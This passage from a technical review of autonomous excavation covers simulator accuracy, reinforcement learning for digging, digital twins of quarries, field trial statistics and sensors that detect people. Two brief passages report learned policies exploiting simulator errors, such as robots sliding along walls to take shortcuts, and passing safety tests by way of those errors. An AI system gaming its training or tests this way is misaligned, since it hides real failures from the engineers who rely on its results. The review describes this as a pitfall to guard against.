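Finer particles did not reliably make the simulation more realistic. Aoshima and Servin think most of the remaining error comes from their simple model of the engine and hydraulics, in which the boom, bucket and wheels don't have to share limited power as they do on the real loader. Coarse particles did cause some obvious errors. In the shallow pass, 400 mm particles locked together and blocked the bucket, but the bucket slid under the same particles when it moved along the ground.

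The error would probably be larger than 10% at a new site. Aoshima and Servin used the real-time hybrid to find the control signals that best reproduced these loadings, and adjusted the friction of the tyres and bucket at the same stage. The 10% figure therefore partly measures how well the simulator fits data it had already been tuned to. They also used one uniform gravel and expect larger errors in broken rock or sticky soil.

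A simulator with these errors may still be good enough to choose a controller. Aoshima and Servin studied a controller that lifts or tilts the bucket when the force in the boom passes a threshold. They couldn't run more field trials, so they tuned it in the fast hybrid simulator and tested it in the finest particle model instead. The loader moved at most 416 kg per second in the hybrid and 366 in the particle model. But the settings chosen in the hybrid came within 2% of the best result in the particle model. In ten further tests with other ranges of settings, the average loss was 5%.

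Using the fast hybrid simulator to choose settings worked for productivity but would not have worked for energy use. In the particle models, the controller became steadily more efficient as the bucket's path got shallower, but in the hybrids its efficiency hardly changed. Anyone using the hybrids to find the most efficient settings would have been choosing almost at random.

### Learning to dig by trial and error

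In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its *policy* (the rule that turns what it senses into an action) to collect more reward.

Errors in a simulator cause more trouble when a program is trained in it, because the program can learn to exploit them. Aoshima and Servin describe a navigation study in which simulated robots learned to slide along walls and so took shortcuts through places they should not have been able to pass. A digging program could similarly learn a movement that fills the bucket only because the simulated soil is too easy to push.

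The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which developers vary the properties of the simulated soil, machine and sensors from one episode to the next. A policy that depends on one exact value will then often fail and lose reward. If developers vary the properties too much, the policy becomes overcautious or learns nothing.

#### Removing buried obstacles

Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and Japan's Public Works Research Institute trained an excavator to dig obstacles out of the ground with an ordinary bucket (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*). An excavator can rarely lift out a half-buried object in one movement, so it has to clear the surrounding soil and look again after every dig.

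The policy receives two small maps before each dig, one of ground height and one of where the obstacle is. It then outputs four numbers: the two coordinates of the digging point, the depth and the distance to drag the bucket. A fixed program turns these into a path of 41 points. An episode allows eight digs and succeeds if the obstacle leaves the work area within them.

The simulated soil consisted of cubes about 20 cm wide, which are far coarser than real soil but still took a lot of computation. The team therefore began with an obstacle on bare ground, with no cubes. Once the policy succeeded often enough, they added a thin layer of soil, and finally heaps that buried the obstacle. Each dig in the last stage took about 20 times as much computing time as one in the first.

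With this gradual training, the policy succeeded in more than 90% of attempts within three days on one workstation. A policy trained only on buried obstacles succeeded in about 20% after a week.

The team also measured the effect of randomisation by retraining the policy with some values fixed. They tested each version in simulation on seven obstacle shapes in varied conditions, with 100 attempts per shape, and repeated the whole experiment five times.

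| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Soil, obstacle and camera all varied | 91% |
| Camera fixed | 77% |
| Obstacle properties fixed | 69% |
| Soil properties fixed | 61% |
| Only details such as the starting position varied | 33% |
| No learning: dig at a fixed offset from the obstacle | 24% |

Kadokawa and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on a real 12-ton Hitachi excavator with I-shaped and L-shaped steel obstacles on uneven open ground. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the version trained without the main randomisation and the rule without learning each succeeded less than 20% of the time. This is good evidence that a policy can transfer even when the simulated soil looks nothing like real soil, provided that the range of simulated behaviour includes the real behaviour. In a rougher check of that range, the team gave the real and simulated excavators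 the same commands and varied the weight of the simulated soil particles. The resulting range of simulated bucket paths included the real ones.

The real excavator took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with 100 for a licensed operator. Each dig takes about 40 seconds because the policy can't detect an obstacle falling out of the bucket during the dig, so the bucket moves cautiously through the many points on its path.

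The success rate also applies only to limited conditions. Safety limits on size and weight kept logs and rocks out of the real trials, so the team tested them only in a second simulator. The training assumed flat ground and obstacles that don't bend or break. On a slope, the force of the soil on the bucket could lift the excavator or make it slide.

#### Capturing a rock

In *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator*, Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo (2025) of Tampere University in Finland worked entirely in simulation. They trained a policy to scoop up a single large rock with a 66-tonne Caterpillar excavator and carry it to a target point. The simulation used a hybrid soil model from Algoryx. The policy sets the speeds of the boom, arm and bucket 60 times a second.

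A simple reward, given only when the rock arrives, would leave the program guessing for a long time. Molaei and colleagues therefore used a guiding reward, calculated at every step:

reward = −x²/13 − z²/8 − energy − abruptness − tilt² + 5 if the rock is at the target

Here x and z are the horizontal and vertical distances from the rock to the target in metres. For example, a rock 3 m away horizontally and 1.5 m too low subtracts 0.69 + 0.28, or about one point, per step. Bringing it within 20 cm in both directions adds five points per step, as long as the cab tilts by less than 0.1 radians, or about 6°. The energy and abruptness terms penalise forceful and jerky movements.

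Training took 15 million steps and 17 hours. Each attempt lasted at most 500 steps, about eight seconds, so the program made at least 30,000 attempts. The team varied the rock's weight, shape and position but used only flat ground and one type of soil.

They then tested the policy for ten episodes in each of three conditions. It succeeded nine times in conditions like those in training, eight times with new rock shapes and seven times in sand. Two people also did the task with a keyboard and a flat screen. After 100 practice attempts each, one succeeded eight times out of ten and the other succeeded four times.

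Molaei and colleagues conclude that the policy is not sensitive to the type of soil, but ten episodes are too few to support this. Seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The comparison with humans is also weak, because two people using a keyboard do not represent a trained operator in a cab well.

The largest difference between the simulation and a real excavator is probably in the hydraulics. The simulated excavator carried out each speed command immediately. With the delays of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds that Lee and Brell-Cokcan measured, this policy would issue 6 to 24 more commands before the first took effect. The policy also received the exact position of the rock's centre of mass, which a real excavator would have to estimate from camera images. Molaei and colleagues list both problems and expect the policy to need further training on real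 data.

The reward has no penalty for a failed attempt either, although the team warns that a fast-moving bucket can throw the rock. Training does not teach the program to avoid a danger that is missing from both the reward and the simulation.

#### Other transfers to real machines

Policies trained in simulation have had mixed results on real loaders. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested one such policy, for bucket filling, on a Mustang loader in wet sand and stone while a person drove the loader forward. In the compacted material, the forces on the bucket were so large that the lower-level controller could not follow the policy's commands, and the boom and bucket vibrated.

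*Heavy Metal Acrobatics* reports that policies trained in simulation swung a 5-tonne John Deere loader up onto two wheels, drove it over rough ground in that position and set it down again. The test required an accurate model of the machine's own movement but involved no digging.

### Testing safety on a copy of the site

The 90% success rate for obstacle removal doesn't measure whether the excavator would stop for a person, because the simulation contained only the machine, the soil and the obstacles. A simulated safety test needs to include the people, vehicles and mistakes that could lead to an accident. It also needs simulated sensors to cover the whole control stack. *TERA* (2025) describes a simulator that combines ground that changes shape, a controllable excavator and realistic camera and sensor data.

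Mälardalen University's SUCCESS project, which analysed the hazards of Volvo's Electric Site, also built a digital twin of the quarry, a simulation designed to mirror one particular place. The researchers adapted simulators that Volvo uses to train drivers. *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* (SUCCESS Project Team, 2020) describes a model with loading, dumping, charging and parking areas connected by fixed paths. Three autonomous haulers travelled along the paths, each with its own route planner and collision avoidance. A simulated fleet manager gave each hauler a list of paths and let it start on the next one when there was room.

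The team wrote safety requirements from their hazard analysis into the twin as short programs. One rule allows only one hauler at the loading point. When a second arrives, the site's server holds it in a queue until the first has left, then lets it in at no more than 20 km/h. The project also used software boundaries to keep haulers away from a broken-down vehicle or out of an area when the connection to the server fails.

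The report describes three scenarios, each with two haulers. In the first, both had correct instructions and finished without a collision. In the second, one was given a wrong path, so it took an unplanned route and finished late. Taking that route could have caused an accident if people had been working there. In the third, a wrong instruction sent one hauler along a fast path towards the other. Both had collision avoidance, but they collided because there was not enough room to brake.

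The collision in the twin is a useful result because it shows, without risking real haulers, that collision avoidance cannot always make up for an error in the fleet manager. But the team had to think of the wrong instruction before testing it, and the hazard analysis had already identified it as dangerous. The twin showed what the error could lead to and how the machines would interact.

Whether the same collision would happen in the quarry depends on the haulers' speeds and brakes. The report lists the fast path's speed as 50 metres per second, which is 180 km/h, so the intended unit is presumably km/h. At 50 km/h, with a one-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², two haulers approaching each other need about 124 m between them to stop. At 20 km/h they need about 27 m. If the simulated haulers did travel at 50 metres per second, they would need about 1,350 m, and the collision would be weak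 evidence of what would happen at the real site.

The University of York, whose safety programme funded the project, reports that the twin enabled the team to verify their safety requirements. This is reasonable if it means that the rules worked as intended in the scenarios the team ran. Showing that the real haulers would behave the same way would require comparing their braking, positioning and communication delays with those in the simulation. Mälardalen University later ran another project, funded by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Vinnova's *Efficient Safety in Complex Autonomous Production Environments* reports that this project produced a safety controller and moving software boundaries for autonomous mines. That team also used simulation to validate its work.

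### What would make a simulator credible

Simulation is particularly useful for comparing versions of the same software. After retraining a learned controller, a developer can run the old and new versions through the same 10,000 scenarios, with identical soil and the same person stepping out at the same moment, and look at every case where the results differ. Nobody can repeat conditions so exactly on a building site. The developer can also include as many rare events as needed, instead of waiting years for them to happen on site.

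When a simulation makes rare events common, the share of failures in it is not the failure rate on a site. Calculating the site rate means multiplying the chance of failure in each situation by how often that situation occurs on site, then adding up the results. Suppose a simulated excavator fails to stop in 1 of 10,000 encounters with a person in plain view, and in 1 of 10 encounters with a person hidden by a pile. If 1 person in 10,000 is hidden, it fails in about 1.1 of every 10,000 encounters. If 1 in 100 is hidden, it fails in about 11 of every 10,000. The share of people who are hidden has to come from observing real sites. The calculated rate also leaves out any situation that nobody modelled, however dangerous it is.

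A simulator is more credible when it predicts measurements that its developers did not use to tune it. For a digging simulator, that means setting the friction values from some loadings and then predicting others, preferably in another soil. The predictions have to include the quantity in the safety claim, such as peak force or stopping distance.

How accurate a simulation must be depends on how much the real machine varies. Aoshima and Servin suggest that the gap between simulation and reality may count as small if it is less than the natural variation between different instances of the real system. For example, a simulated stopping distance that is 1 m too long matters little if repeated stops by the same truck differ by 3 m, but it matters more if they differ by 20 cm. Measuring this variation requires repeating the same real manoeuvre many times.

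To check whether a simulator is useful for comparing controllers, developers can run several versions of a controller both in simulation and on a real machine, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. Aoshima and Servin describe this measure, which researchers developed for robot navigation. A correlation near 1 means that a controller that does better in simulation usually does better in reality too, even if the simulator gets the absolute figures wrong. Developers have to calculate the correlation separately for each aspect of performance, since a simulator can rank controllers correctly by productivity but wrongly by energy use.

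Safety tests should not use the simulator in which the controller was trained. If the controller has learned to exploit an error in the simulated soil, the same error will help it pass the test. Kadokawa and colleagues reduced this risk by moving their controller to a second simulator with more accurate soil before comparing it with the real excavator. A second simulator may still share assumptions with the first, such as flat ground or perfect hydraulics.

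Finally, testers can stage some of the failures the simulator predicts, at low speed on an empty site. If the twin of the Electric Site predicts that two haulers approaching each other at 10 km/h will stop 5 m apart, a team can test this with two empty haulers, leaving a generous margin, and measure the distance. Agreement at 10 km/h would give some support to the simulated collision at 50 km/h, though less if the brakes heat up or the wheels slide on loose gravel at the higher speed.

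## Field trials of autonomous digging

In a field trial, a real machine digs real ground, so the soil, hydraulics, sensors and weather all affect the result, including effects the simulator leaves out. Field trials are the most direct evidence that a machine can do its job. But they are slow and expensive, so most are short, and the team that built the controller usually runs them.

### From LUCIE to a foundation pit

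David Bradley and Derek Seward developed LUCIE, one of the first autonomous excavators, at Lancaster University in the 1990s. According to *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, the early work on LUCIE focused on dig cycles and did not include perception of the surroundings.

By 2020 Zhao and colleagues at Baidu had an excavator that mapped its surroundings with lidar and cameras. They first tested it in a closed field in eight scenarios, starting with uniform soil and then adding rocks to remove, obstacles to avoid and puddles. They report success in all eight but do not say how many times they tried each.

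The team then put a 6.5-ton machine to work in a waste disposal plant, beside a pile that could collapse and in dust that can be toxic to people. It ran for 24 hours without an intervention, handling both wet and dry material. It completed 145 cycles an hour, or one every 25 seconds, and moved about 36 m³ an hour. The trial is strong evidence for that job but weaker evidence for building sites, because the plant was indoors and the excavator did the same job all day. The team had not yet considered snow or ice.

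In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich used their 12-ton walking excavator for a more typical construction job. It dug a pit 15.6 m long, 11.5 m wide and about 1 m deep, and piled the soil around the pit without using a truck. Before it started, people mapped the site, drew the pit and the permitted dumping areas in Google Earth Pro, and marked a fence by hand because the lidar could not detect it. The excavator then made 380 scoops, driving itself between positions, and finished in 4 hours and 25 minutes.

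An average cycle took 32 seconds and lifted 0.45 m³, or about 50 m³ an hour if the excavator did nothing else. Over the whole job it dug 32 m³ an hour, because it also had to drive, smooth the floor and move some soil twice. The finished floor was 7.2 cm from the planned level on average, which is probably good enough for a rough pit but not for a pipe bed. The ETH team attributes the deviation partly to lidar noise and errors in the satellite height.

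The ETH software adapts to the shape of the ground by working from an updated map, so it can replan after a spill or a collapsed wall. But it does not account for soil strength when it chooses a path. The bucket goes down by at most 0.3 m, drags towards the machine until the calculated volume would fill it, and curls shut. Hard ground can stall a bucket on such a path.

### Adapting to the soil

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* (2024), also from ETH, presents a controller trained entirely in simulation. It adjusts the bucket's path to the soil's resistance as the bucket moves, without calculating the soil's cohesion or friction. It also keeps the machine from stalling and the bucket above a set maximum depth. The team used it to dig a complete trench and found its performance competitive with a professional operator's.

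In *Soil-Adaptive Autonomous Excavation*, Yajima, Katsuma and colleagues estimate the soil's density from its bulking factor, which is how much the soil expands when a bucket loosens it. A genetic algorithm, which generates many paths and keeps improving the best ones, then plans the digging. In field experiments in soft soil, this method was 27.7% more efficient than digging with fixed parameters. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain against better-chosen fixed parameters or in hard soil.

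Soil can also contain things that a bucket shouldn't push against. Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *ExT*, trained one neural network to dig, dump, move the arm and recover when the bucket hits something hidden. It learned to recover from 2,000 simulated collisions in which a person, controlling the excavator remotely, opened the bucket and pulled the arm back. On ETH's real excavator, the network recovered from hitting a buried rock. It also completed six full cycles, averaging 36 seconds and 0.96 m³ each. On average, the bucket missed its target by about 11 cm when it started digging and about 7 cm when it dumped.

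This kind of recovery protects the excavator better than it protects buried objects, because a plastic pipe may break before the arm stalls.

### Picking up boulders

*Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* gives the most informative success figures of these trials, because it reports every condition separately and describes the failures. The 12-ton ETH excavator had to pick up a single rock with an ordinary digging bucket. A person clicked on five pixels of the rock in a camera image. Software then tracked the rock and passed 20 lidar points on its surface to the controller.

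The controller adapts to the soil using the torque at each joint, which the computer estimates from hydraulic pressure. When torque is high as the bucket enters the ground, the bucket drags along the surface. Its horizontal path is then about 40% longer than in soft soil, where torque is low and the bucket goes in more directly.

The team made ten attempts in each of four conditions, and an operator with about 300 hours of excavator experience did the same.

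| Rock and soil | Autonomous | Operator | 95% range for the autonomous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m, soft | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 55% to over 99% |
| 0.7 m, soft | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 0.4 m, hard | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 0.7 m, hard | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| All | 28 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 53% to 83% |

The last column gives confidence intervals, which are ranges of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate p measured over n attempts, a rough 95% interval is:

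p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 40, this gives 56% to 84%. The table uses the exact binomial calculation, which is more reliable for small samples. For the operator's 33 successes, the exact range is 67% to 93%.

The two overall ranges overlap a lot. If the machine and the operator were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more successes in roughly three out of ten such trials. A trial would need about 180 attempts by each to reliably distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 83%. The observed difference between 70% and 83% is therefore weak evidence that the operator was better, and no evidence that the machine was as good.

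Soil made a bigger difference than who controlled the bucket. The machine succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts in soft soil and 11 of 20 in hard soil. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, but the failures suggest a physical cause. In hard soil, a rock slides along the ground instead of into the bucket unless the teeth dig in far enough.

Most failures came from losing sight of the rock. The camera and lidar were on the cabin, so the arm and bucket blocked their view as the bucket approached the rock, and a small rock could disappear. The operator remembered where the rock was, but the tracking software lost it. The lidar also missed the buried part of some rocks. In soft soil, the bucket sometimes filled with earth and the rock fell out as the arm lifted. Imprecise swinging occasionally wedged a large rock against the side of the bucket.

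A rock that stays on the ground delays the work by a few minutes, but one that falls from a raised bucket could kill somebody. A roughly round rock 0.7 m across would weigh around 450 kg. A single success rate counts both failures equally, so a trial meant as safety evidence has to report them separately.

In simulation, the same controller had succeeded in 94% of attempts on average. With small rocks in hard soil, it also succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts, but the real machine succeeded in only 50%. The simulator treated rock and soil separately, so it left out how soil builds up around a rock and fills the bucket. The large rocks in the simulator were bigger than the real ones, which should have made the real trial easier.

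### Continuous digging on a scaled machine

A test of a single scoop or rock is too short to show whether small errors build up as a pile changes shape. Zhao and colleagues tested a scaled hydraulic excavator small enough that they could weigh every load. They compared its learned digging controller with a fixed program that moves the cylinders to set positions. Each made 20 scoops at the same five target points, and the team alternated which went first.

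The learned controller averaged 6.52 kg per scoop and the fixed program 2.68 kg. The learned controller can change its movement as the bucket fills, whereas the fixed program makes the same movement whatever the pile looks like. The team sensibly treated each block of five scoops as one observation, because scoops from the same pile resemble one another. The learned controller scooped more in all four blocks, by 17 to 25 kg. Some of that margin may depend on how well the team tuned the fixed program.

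This comparison excludes three interrupted starts. In one, the approach to the pile was cancelled, and in the other two the learned controller was not ready to start. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring the weight of a scoop. But on a building site each would probably have needed a person's attention, and there were three for 40 completed scoops.

In the three longer runs of five scoops each, the excavator moved 94.75 kg in about ten and a half minutes, equivalent to 538 kg an hour. The equivalent rate was 782 kg an hour for the professional operator and 412 for one of the system's developers. Only the autonomous times include starting up and finishing, so these figures somewhat understate the machine's performance relative to the professional's. The payload had not decreased by the fifth scoop. Zhao and colleagues report three completed runs but do not say how many they started,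 which matters if the runs are used as evidence of reliability.

### How much a clean run proves

Baidu's 24 clean hours still allow one intervention every eight hours, and the same calculation works for a run of any length. The chance of no intervention in T hours, e^(−λT), drops to 5% when λT is about 3, so the highest hourly rate λ that still fits the result reasonably well is:

λ = 3 / T

Interventions could still come as often as once every T/3 hours. The table applies this bound to trials with no reported interventions.

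| Trial | Length of run | Interventions could still come every |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (Baidu), waste plant | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, pit | 4 hours 25 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| Zhao and colleagues, scaled excavator | 10.6 minutes in total | 3.5 minutes |
| Zhai and colleagues, six cycles | 3.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The trials in the bottom two rows were too short to rule out a failure every few minutes, but they don't show that the machines fail that often. This is not a criticism of the teams, who set out to show that their method works at all.

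The same rule applies to counts. After n attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, although this overstates the upper limit when n is very small. Baidu's machine completed about 3,480 cycles in 24 hours, so a failure that stops the machine happens at most about once in 1,160 cycles under those conditions.

The rule assumes a constant rate, so a 24-hour trial in one plant cannot bound the rate on a wet slope. Serious injuries are also far too rare to measure in trials of this length. Showing that a machine causes fewer than one per million hours would take 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years of nonstop work by a single machine.

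### Comparisons with operators

Nearly every trial compares the machine with a human operator, usually only one, so the result depends on how that person works. In Baidu's truck-loading test, the autonomous excavator was slightly slower than the operator but filled its bucket more, so it moved about 15% more soil per hour. If the operator had filled the bucket completely in the same time, their hourly output would have been almost identical.

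Human operators vary in style and skill. When two people dug the same rock piles for Artan and colleagues, one was significantly more aggressive than the other. The operator in the ETH boulder trial had about 300 hours of experience, while the person who competed against the obstacle-removing excavator of Kadokawa and colleagues had a licence and more than a year of professional work. The ETH pit trial had no human operator for comparison, so the team compared its 32-second cycle with a 30-second cycle from another study. They warned that machine size, soil and the method of unloading all affect cycle time.

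Kadokawa and colleagues timed each phase and found that the operator removed obstacles with more scoops than the machine, but each scoop was much shorter. Most of the difference in time came from the machine digging slowly to avoid dropping an obstacle unnoticed. The machine also took 14 seconds to throw each load aside, about twice as long as the operator. These timings suggest that a sensor for dropped objects might speed up the machine, which developers could not learn from the total times alone.

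Digging better than an operator also doesn't show that a machine is safer. Operators stop when they see someone near the bucket, and none of these comparisons tests whether the machine does.

### What the trials rarely report

The most obvious gap in the reporting is how often people intervened. Baidu reports an intervention rate, but most teams report only successes, and there is no agreed rule for counting a failed start or a person clicking on a target. Without a count of all attempts, readers can't tell whether ten successes came from ten attempts or fifteen.

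Autonomous digging in bad weather has mostly been shown in demonstrations. Kadokawa and colleagues ran their excavator in the rain without retuning it, but with only one shape of steel obstacle. In another demonstration, it dug a trench 10 m long, 3 m wide and 1 m deep in ground with buried obstacles. It put loads with obstacles on one side and loads without them on the other, and moved itself forward as it went, which comes closer to real work than most tests. The team reports no success rates for either demonstration.

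Trials also rarely use mixed soil. Zhao and colleagues used one soil for the scaled excavator, and the ETH boulder trial used soft and hard soil separately. On a site, a single scoop may pass through loose fill into hard clay, so a controller that has just adapted to the fill reaches the clay at full depth.

None of these teams reports a trial with ground crew working nearby. Putting people beside an unproven machine would be reckless, but the most important safety question, whether these machines are safe around people, remains open. Kadokawa and colleagues warn that losing communication with a moving excavator could cause unintended movement or a collision, and say that safe ways to test for this have yet to be developed.

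Finally, the people who built the controllers ran these trials. Developers choose the soil, the target and the day, and after months of work they know which conditions suit their machine, so they may favour it without meaning to. This doesn't make the results false, and several of the teams are frank about their failures.

### A better trial

A trial could fill most of these gaps with existing technology. The developer would first state a claim, for example that the excavator successfully loads a truck, without spilling over the cab, in at least 90% of attempts in four named soils, dry or wet. An independent team would publish the claim, the definition of success and the number of attempts before testing begins.

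The number of attempts required depends on the claim being tested. The table shows how much testing it takes to support two claims at 95% confidence, for different numbers of failures or interventions.

| Failures or interventions | Attempts to show at least 90% success | Hours to show at most one intervention per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 300 |
| 1 | 46 | 474 |
| 2 | 61 | 630 |

The testers would make 46 attempts per condition, to allow for one failure in each condition. Four soils, each tested dry and wet, give eight conditions and 368 attempts. If each attempt is a truckload of ten scoops at 32 seconds per scoop, the trial would take about 33 hours of digging, or less than a week. One soil should be layered, with something hard hidden in it.

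The testers, not the developer, would pick the plots, and would measure the soil's strength and moisture before each session. They would spread the attempts for each condition over several plots and days, because 46 truckloads from one pile on one afternoon are closer to one observation than 46. They would also run the conditions in random order, so that changes caused by warming oil or bucket wear do not look like effects of the soil. At least five operators should do the same task on the same plots.

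Every attempt would count from the start command, including failed starts. For each intervention, the testers would record the time, the cause, how long the machine stood still and whether anybody had to walk up to it. They would classify failures by consequence as lost time, damage to the work or the machine, or danger to a person. A rock dropped from a raised bucket would count as danger to a person even if nobody was within 100 m.

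The testers would also introduce faults and hazards deliberately. They would smear mud on the lidar, cut the radio link in the middle of a swing, bury a length of pipe that the drawings don't show, and move pedestrian dummies into the zone. They would measure whether the excavator reaches a safe state. They need to try each fault with the arm in several positions, since a full bucket over a truck and an empty one on the ground call for different responses.

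The endurance test needs far more time. Three machines working ten-hour shifts for ten days would reach 300 hours, and using three reduces the risk that the result reflects the quirks of one excavator. Those hours would give only an overall rate for the mixture of conditions. A separate rate for wet clay would need 300 hours in wet clay.

If the developer retrains the controller after the first week of a trial, the earlier hours were logged with a different controller, so the count of trial hours should start again. Only the evidence for parts that the retraining left unchanged, such as a separate safety monitor, would carry over.

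## Tests of whether machines detect people in time

Field trials of digging keep people away from the machine, so the evidence about detection comes from separate tests with dummies, volunteers wearing tags, and photographs. Many of these tests show whether a sensor can detect a person at all, but on a building site it must also do so early enough for a machine weighing several tonnes to stop.

### How sensors find a person, and what hides one

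Engineers use four main kinds of sensor to find people near machines, and each has different weaknesses.

| Condition | Lidar | Radar | Camera | Worn tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Reflects the laser and hides what is behind | Little effect | Hides the person | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Scatters the laser | Little effect | Blurs the image | Little effect |
| Darkness | No effect | No effect | Needs lighting | No effect |
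| Crouching or lying down | Fewer points; software may class the person as ground | Weaker echo; a still person may not register | Posture may be unlike the training pictures | Little effect |
| Person behind a soil heap | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Often detected |
| Person behind the machine's arm | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Weaker signal |

A lidar finds people by shape. Software separates the measured points on the ground from the rest, then groups the rest into objects. If the beams are 0.2° apart, or 7 cm at a distance of 20 m, about 24 rows of points land on a standing adult, 11 on a crouching one and four on one lying down. The software can easily mistake those four rows for a ridge of soil.

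In *Autoware in Construction*, Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026) adapted Autoware, open-source software for self-driving road vehicles, to a large construction dump truck. Autoware's usual ground filter classed uneven ground as obstacles under one group of settings and small obstacles such as rocks as ground under another. It also misclassified parts of a mannequin that a newer filter separated from the ground correctly.

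Dust is harder to filter out. One laser pulse can produce several echoes, and when the truck's lidars recorded the strongest, nearby dust dominated the result. Recording the last echo preserved more of what was behind the cloud. Dust echoes were also weak, so the software removes weak points above the ground. In a test, a mannequin and traffic cones still gave strong echoes from behind dense dust raised by a vehicle. However, Otsuki and colleagues report no miss rate, and a worker in dark, wet clothing might reflect weakly enough for the filter to remove them too.

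Radar works through dust and rain, but an annex to ISO 16001, the standard for detection systems on earthmoving machines, lists its drawbacks (ISO, 2017). Radar does not distinguish people from other objects, and simple types that measure motion have difficulty detecting anything stationary. With some designs, a large object further away can mask a small one close to the sensor. A worker kneeling still in front of a parked truck would be hard to detect because the worker is not moving and the truck could mask them.

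Camera software learns from labelled pictures to distinguish a person from a rock, but it may miss people who look unlike those in the pictures. Caterpillar's *Collision Mitigation System for Medium Wheel Loaders* warns that the system may not detect people who are crouching or lying down, or anybody in low light, rain, snow or fog. Pipe layers crouch for much of the day, and winter shifts often start before dawn.

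Worn tags exchange signals with the machine, so they can work without light or a clear view. But the system can't detect anyone without a tag, such as a visitor or a worker who left theirs behind. ISO notes that a radio tag's signal is too weak to pass through the human body, so a tag on the chest may not register when the machine is behind its wearer.

*Smart Glasses-Based Personnel Proximity Warning System for Improving Pedestrian Safety* describes a test at a mine in Busan, South Korea, in which an excavator carrying eight Bluetooth beacons drove at 10 to 20 km/h towards a pedestrian whose smart glasses received the signals. Researchers repeated this five times at each of eight facing angles and checked whether the alert came before the excavator was within 10 m. At 20 km/h, a pedestrian alerted at 10 m has 1.8 seconds to get out of the way. Five runs are too few to say much about any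 one angle, because even five successes out of five would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%.

A boom 0.6 m wide and 1.5 m from a cab camera hides a strip 3.2 m wide at 8 m from the camera, which is enough to hide a whole pipe crew. A second camera on the other side of the boom covers most of the strip.

Sensors must also point in the direction the software assumes. Large trucks often travel to a site in pieces, and Otsuki and colleagues warn that crews may remove or shift the sensors during reassembly. A pointing error of 1° shifts the calculated position of a person 20 m away by 35 cm.

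Combining sensors can cover some of these gaps. *Prevention of Collisions Between Mobile Machinery and Pedestrian Workers*, a review that included consultation with suppliers, found that technical, human and organisational factors complicate the choice between technologies.

### How much time there is to stop

An excavator swinging at ten turns a minute rotates 60° every second. Its counterweight, 3 m from the pivot, moves at about 3 m/s, and a bucket 8 m from the pivot moves at about 8 m/s. The angle the machine covers before it stops is:

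angle = ω × t + ω × s / 2

ω is the swing speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and s is the braking time. ISO 16001 allows a detection system up to 0.3 seconds to respond once a person is in its zone. Suppose the hydraulics take another 0.2 seconds, which is within the range Lee and Brell-Cokcan measured on a demolition machine. The table assumes that braking takes one or two seconds from full speed and half as long from half speed.

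| Swing speed | Braking time from full speed | Angle before stopping | Path of counterweight | Path of bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns a minute | 1 s | 60° | 3.1 m | 8.4 m |
| 10 turns a minute | 2 s | 90° | 4.7 m | 12.6 m |
| 5 turns a minute | 1 s | 22.5° | 1.2 m | 3.1 m |
| 5 turns a minute | 2 s | 30° | 1.6 m | 4.2 m |

At full speed, the bucket will hit anybody standing less than 8.4 m ahead on its path, even with a detector that never misses, because the machine swings 60° before it stops. Halving the swing speed would reduce that angle to 22.5°, whereas instantaneous detection would reduce it only to 42°. Braking harder also helps, up to the point where it tips the machine or spills the load.

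A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 2.3 m during the quicker stop from full speed and about 3.8 m during the slower one. The machine must therefore respond to anyone within 5 to 7 m of the pivot at the rear, and within 10 to 12 m wherever the bucket can reach. A circle with a radius of 10.3 m covers about 330 m², compared with the 200 m² the bucket can sweep. Errors in the person's measured position further enlarge the area where the machine must respond.

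These distances assume the sensor has a clear view from the edge of the danger area. A person who steps out from behind a soil heap 1 m outside the bucket's circle can enter it in 0.7 seconds, before the machine can stop. Only a slower swing, a tag, or a sensor mounted somewhere other than the excavator would help.

For forward and reverse travel, ISO (2023) gives a similar calculation in ISO 21815-3. The warning distance has to cover detecting the person, assessing the risk, reacting and stopping, plus a safety margin. In one example, on a 10% slope of dry, hard ground, ISO allows 0.3 seconds for detection and assessment and 2.5 seconds for the reaction. The truck then needs 130 m to stop from 40 km/h, or 30 m from 10 km/h. Before any margin, the total distances are 161 m and 38 m. These sample figures show manufacturers how to state their assumptions and are not measurements of a particular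 truck.

### What the ISO standards test

To test a detection system under ISO 16001, testers place a person or a standard dummy at points around the machine and map the zone in which the system detects it. The signal must be unambiguous and uninterrupted. The system must check itself continuously for faults such as a broken wire, and the operator must need at least two separate actions to turn off the warning. False signals from weather or from objects outside the zone should be minimised, but the standard's general requirements set no numerical limit on false signals or on the share of people missed. Passing therefore shows where the system detects a standard target. This is necessary, but it is little evidence that the system would detect a worker kneeling in dust.

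ISO 21815 covers systems that warn of a collision or intervene to prevent one. Part 1 (ISO, 2022) defines a false positive as an unnecessary action by the system and a false negative as the lack of a necessary one. It also includes a test for false positives. Part 3 covers forward and reverse travel.

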